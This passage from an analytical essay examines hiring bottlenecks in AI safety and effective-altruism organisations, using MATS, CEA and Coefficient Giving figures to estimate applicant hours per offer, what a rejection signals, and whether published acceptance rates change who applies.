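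The evidence of a shortage is less clear for operations. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of posts on hiring and reported, from anecdotal evidence, that many generalist openings draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Senior operations staff who also know the field well seem especially scarce. Kidd told Haimes that organizations of 10 to 30 people most needed "amplifiers", who manage people and projects and understand the research. MATS hired 2% to 3% of applicants for its own operations jobs, which Kidd considers a different kind of role from amplifiers. Żurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders and very little public information about hiring in policy organizations.

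The sharpest recent dispute was about grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that such money often sits unused when there are too few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer people in a round than it had planned. It advertised for at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists across five teams, and extended the deadline by a week because too few people had applied.

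According to a rejection email that a commenter later posted, the round received more than 1,500 applications. This is compatible with the earlier statement about a shortage, because applications tend to arrive late, as they did at ERA, and the total is weak evidence of how many applicants were above the bar. Some readers nevertheless thought it showed that the shortage was invented.

When a commenter asked why Coefficient Giving did not hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser replied that too few applicants were above its bar, as far as it could tell with limited time to assess them. The bar was high partly because managers' time was scarce. Generalist grantmaking jobs often suited people straight out of university, but the organization could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Another commenter said that it should then hire more managers.

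A shortage of people above the bar can reflect a shortage of management capacity. An employer with few managers has to look for people who need little managing, and few applicants are like that. With more managers, it could lower the bar, and some of the applicants it now rejects would pass. Coefficient Giving therefore seems to have much the same problem Muehlhauser described in 2018, although the newer post presents it as a lack of suitable people.

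### Figures that would tell the bottlenecks apart

Employers already have most of the data needed to tell which bottleneck they face. The table gives the pattern that each would usually produce.

| Figure | Too few applicants | Too few above the bar | Too little capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants per place | Few | Many | Many |
| Applicants above the bar per place | Often under one | Often under one | Well over one |
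| Advertised roles left empty | Many | Many | Few, as the employer advertises few |
| Time to fill a role | Long, with repeat adverts | Long, with repeat adverts | Long only if assessment is slow |

Employers usually publish only the number of applicants per place, which is not enough to tell the second problem from the third. Mieux Donner and MATS also counted the acceptable applicants, and each found more than it had places for. Żurek reports that some fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, even though many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants. This would be strong evidence of a shortage of applicants above the bar, but it comes from research that Żurek had not yet published.

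An employer whose offers are often declined can find suitable people but fails to hire them, perhaps because of pay or location, or because other employers want the same few candidates. Eighteen people declined offers from MATS in summer 2026, while nobody declined an offer from CEA in the rounds it published.

Because the hiring bar depends partly on capacity, employers would also need to say how many more applicants they would have hired with another experienced manager. If Coefficient Giving said twenty, it would need managers more than it needed applicants.

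## What the figures tell an applicant

Applicants mostly want to know whether an application is worth the hours it takes and how much a rejection should change their view of their own ability. They can't learn either directly from an acceptance rate.

### Deciding whether to apply

Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2021), in *When to Apply?*, write the decision as an inequality. Someone who goes by the average outcome should apply if

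P × A₁ + (1 − P) × A₀ − c ≥ A

P is the applicant's estimate of their chance of getting the place, A₁ is the value of applying and getting it, A₀ is the value of applying and not getting it, c is what the applicant gives up to apply, and A is the value of not applying. If rejected applicants go back to what they were doing, A₀ equals A and the condition becomes A₁ − A ≥ c/P. If c is measured in hours, c/P is the number of hours of applying per offer, and the place has to be worth at least that much more than the alternative.

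The blogger yeedrag logged 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS in the round before summer 2026: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions from individual streams, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. Dividing 22 hours by the summer round's offer rate of 5.7% gives about 385 hours per offer, but most applicants spend less time because they never reach the later stages.

The table below uses MATS's stage counts for summer 2026 and assumes that each task took as long as it took yeedrag, that everyone who passed stage 1 took the coding test, and that everyone a stream contacted did a work test.

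| Point reached | Average hours still to come | Chance of an offer | Hours per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before applying | 11.3 | 5.7% | 197 |
| Passed stage 1 | 8.0 | 6.3% | 127 |
| Reached stage 3 | 14.9 | 15.7% | 95 |
| Contacted by a stream | 3.0 | 24.3% | 12 |

For an average applicant, an offer has to be worth about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, to justify applying. This threshold falls at each stage because the hours already spent can't be recovered. Someone who is unsure can fill in the four-hour form and, if they reach stage 3, decide then whether to spend 13 hours on the stream questions.

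Applying often takes less effort than the figures indicate, because applicants can reuse their work. Yeedrag copied polished answers from the MATS form into other applications, and Astra, another AI safety fellowship, accepted the same coding score and references.

CEA estimated that people who got past its application form spent an average of 1.9 hours on the rest of the process, with a range of 0.8 to 4.6. The average is low because few people reach the work trial, which takes around 20 hours. About 182 people got past the form in the seven full rounds and seven got jobs, which makes about 50 applicant hours per hire, excluding the form itself. If the form took everyone an hour, the total would be about 100 hours per hire, more than half of it spent on forms. Employers can also underestimate how long their forms take, as ERA did.

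The chance of success is harder to estimate than the hours because it varies widely between applicants. Yeedrag spent about 60 hours on seven programmes and got three offers, or one per 20 hours. One came from ERA after 3.5 hours, although yeedrag believed only about 1% of ERA's applicants got an offer. People who do well are probably more likely to publish such a log, but the gap between 20 hours and 197 is large.

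MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows more clearly how much the odds vary between applicants. Streams ranked 0.9% of the lowest-scoring fifth of empirical applicants and 28.7% of the highest-scoring fifth. Under the same assumptions about hours, applicants in the bottom fifth collectively spend roughly 900 hours applying for each ranking they receive, compared with roughly 73 hours in the top fifth.

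MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that even among finalists (people who reached stage 3), low scorers had almost no chance, but its table contradicts this. The table divides 575 empirical finalists into ten groups by score. Streams ranked 19.0%, 6.8%, 30.4% and 1.6% of the four lowest groups, or 33 people out of 235. The analysis suggests a cut-off around the 30th to 40th percentile would exclude nobody with a real chance, but it would have excluded 32 or 33 people whom streams wanted.

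Some of those people probably reached stage 3 by another route. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked 8 of 14 people who had missed the cut but had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate selection process, and none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the regular way. An applicant whose work a mentor already knows may therefore have a much better chance than their score suggests.

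Repeat applicants also did better. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 people who had applied before and 6.2% of the 1,633 who had not. MATS attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages, but among empirical finalists the figures were still 25.9% and 14.6%. People who came close the first time are probably more likely to try again, so the gap does not show that applying twice improves anyone's chances.

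MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* has a similar problem. Streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of everyone else, but the second group includes people who dropped out before supplying any references. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the share ranked was 15.1% among the fifth of applicants who agreed most with MATS about which AI risks matter most, and 3.8% among the fifth who agreed least. Applicants with such referees overlap with those who agreed most, so an applicant cannot multiply the two advantages together.

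### Interpreting a rejection

When an organization rejects nearly everyone, a rejection carries little information about the applicant. Suppose that 400 of MATS's 2,203 summer applicants would have made good fellows, and that all 126 offers went to people in that group. A rejection would then lower an applicant's chance of being in the group from 18% to 13%. A rejection at stage 1 is worse news, because MATS turned away only about 10% of applicants there.

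Real selectors also make mistakes. How many they make depends on *predictive validity*, which is how well a selection score forecasts later performance. The usual measure is the correlation between the two. Employers struggle to measure it because they only see the performance of the people they hired, which leads to range restriction. Here is an example with ten applicants:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
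|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Later performance | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Across all ten people, the correlation is 0.90. The four top scorers have an average performance of 8.5, while four people picked at random would average 5.5. But an employer that hires those top four sees only the last four columns, where the correlation is zero, and might drop the test as useless.

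The effect is usually less extreme. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5 across the whole pool, the correlation among the top tenth of scorers is about 0.23.

MATS's coding test looks much like the test in the example. MATS measured how well it predicted admission using the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table's figures for the coding test come from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, and those for the application as a whole come from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. Sample sizes are in brackets.

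| Cohort | Coding test: AUC for admission | Coding test: correlation with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings explained by the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 (499) | −0.11 (57) | 8% (57) |
| 8 | 0.70 (894) | −0.18 (70) | 34% (67) |
| 9 | 0.78 (924) | +0.02 (71) | 26% (55) |

MATS gives no margins of error for the correlations. With about 70 fellows per cohort, each correlation has a margin of roughly 0.24 either way. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of about 0.14, so a strong positive correlation among admitted fellows is unlikely.

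Range restriction could explain why. Fellows who did badly on the test must have impressed MATS in some other way, which lowers the correlation further. A good coding score does not guarantee an offer. Yeedrag scored 600 out of 600 and got no offer, but knew people who had got in with 480 or 500.

According to MATS's summary, applications explain at most about 25% of the variation in ratings, although two of its three figures are higher. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* also gives smaller samples, 37 and 58, for the first two cohorts.

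Range restriction makes these percentages lower than they would be in the whole pool, while small samples make them higher. With 60 people, a model with seven predictors explains about a tenth of the variation by chance alone. The 8% for cohort 7, whose model had fewer predictors, may be little more than chance.

MATS concludes that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork. The second claim is consistent with the data, but the first is harder to check because MATS never sees how the lowest-ranked applicants would have performed. Open Philanthropy had similar trouble assessing applicants, even with work tests and a long trial.

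Selectors also disagree with one another, so a rejection by one team is weak evidence about what the next will decide. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream that gave applicants a five-hour engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26) between MATS's own score and the results of the 87 people who completed the test. Range restriction applies here too, as MATS points out. But of the 80 people this stream rejected after the test, 29% still got a ranking from at least one stream, compared with 19% of all empirical finalists.

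### Encouragement and deterrence

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous post, lists 20 applications and no offers. The author withdrew three applications, and one employer decided not to hire anybody. The applications took about 300 hours, and only four of the 20 hiring processes included any pay. The author had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students. They thought that if they had known how competitive the jobs were, they would have chosen applications more carefully and explored other careers sooner, or at least felt less like a failure.

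A commenter on the post spent about 101 hours on seven applications in 2018 and received three offers. The commenter and the post's author had both applied to the same research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The commenter spent 30 hours on that application and got in, while the author spent 50 hours and did not.

Ávila (2024) wrote *On failing to get EA jobs*, also under a pseudonym, after 18 rejections, 12 of them from EA organizations. Ávila asked employers for shorter first stages, clear requirements, statistics on past cohorts and a sentence of feedback. Two months later, Ávila had about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

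One commenter objected that a line such as "more than half of our successful applicants had PhDs" would put off good candidates, even if the employer gave PhDs no weight. Another replied that the statistic's usefulness depends on how many applicants have PhDs. If 1 in 10 applicants with a PhD is hired and 1 in 100 applicants without one, a PhD is strong evidence about someone's chances, whatever the reason. But if most applicants have PhDs and both groups are hired at the same rate, the statistic is useless.

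The first commenter replied that a PhD may add nothing once applicants know whether they meet the real requirements. Employers could satisfy both sides by stating those requirements and, if they publish a profile, giving each group's success rate instead of its share of those accepted.

High applicant counts might also deter capable people who underrate themselves. In the discussion under *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a recruiter at 80,000 Hours said that women, people from ethnic minorities and people with certain personality types were more likely to "count themselves out". Ball replied that applicants may be the best judges of their own fit. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (2022) calls a popular statistic on this subject unsubstantiated: that men apply when they meet 60% of the requirements and women only when they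 meet all of them.

In the closest experiment, for 16 days in March 2012, LinkedIn showed a random quarter of 2.3 million job seekers how many people had applied, or started to apply, for each job. *The More You Know* (Gee, 2017) reports that when the first job they viewed took applications on LinkedIn itself, 2.54% of those who did not see the number finished an application for it. Seeing the number raised this by 0.09 percentage points, a relative increase of 3.5%. The increase was larger for women.

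High numbers did not clearly put people off, although the estimates are noisy. In a separate survey, half the respondents said they would use such a number to avoid competition.

These results may not carry over to EA jobs. Half of the jobs that people viewed first had 26 applicants or fewer, while many EA jobs have hundreds. LinkedIn also showed a running count of applicants, without the number of places or the share of applicants who succeeded. Gee counted only applications finished within a day, which is a smaller commitment than 22 hours.

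Coffman and colleagues studied uncertainty about the hiring bar. They showed real job adverts to students, mostly Harvard undergraduates, and asked how qualified they felt. They then ran a simulated labour market online and a field experiment with real job seekers. The field experiment took place on the freelancing site UpWork, according to Coffman and Collis's (2022) registration of a follow-up. In fields that people associate with men, women rated their own ability lower and also thought the bar was higher for everyone.

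Stating the required qualifications more precisely led more qualified women to apply. The published version, *Whether to Apply* (2024), reports mixed effects for men.

This supports stating clear requirements, as Ávila requests, and the seniority wanted, as ERA advises, more than it supports publishing acceptance rates. Applicants can't tell from an acceptance rate what standard they have to meet.

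The selection method may also affect who applies. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simulated labour market, hiding applicants' gender and age made people who did not fit the stereotype for a coding task more likely to apply. Organizations that grade anonymously, as Giving What We Can does, could say so in their adverts.

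No EA or AI safety organization appears to have tested whether its published statistics change who applies. An organization could test this by showing the figures to a random half of the visitors to its application page, then comparing how many people in each half apply and how far they get. Until then, the best way to judge each kind of information is by which decisions it could improve.

| Information | Most useful for | Main weakness |
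|---|---|---|
| Bare acceptance rate | A rough idea of the odds | Depends on advertising and hides differences between applicants |
| Counts at each stage | Deciding whether to continue | Of limited use without the hours each stage takes |
| Profile of people accepted | Estimating one's own chance | Misleads without the same profile for all applicants |
| Time required | Choosing between applications | Employers may guess low |
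| Individual feedback | Deciding what to change next time | Comes after the hours are spent and takes staff time |

Employers could publish stage counts and honest time estimates with little effort, and these would improve the most decisions. They could get the time estimates by surveying applicants. Feedback takes more work. Writing one sentence to every finalist whom MATS turned down in summer 2026 would take about 56 hours, at five minutes each.

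General feedback is easier to give than individual feedback, but it can fail to explain a particular rejection. A staff member at XLab, a University of Chicago programme that had rejected Ávila, listed its most common reasons for early rejections, including answers that seemed to come from ChatGPT and no sign of the right to work in the US. Ávila reread the application and found none of those faults.
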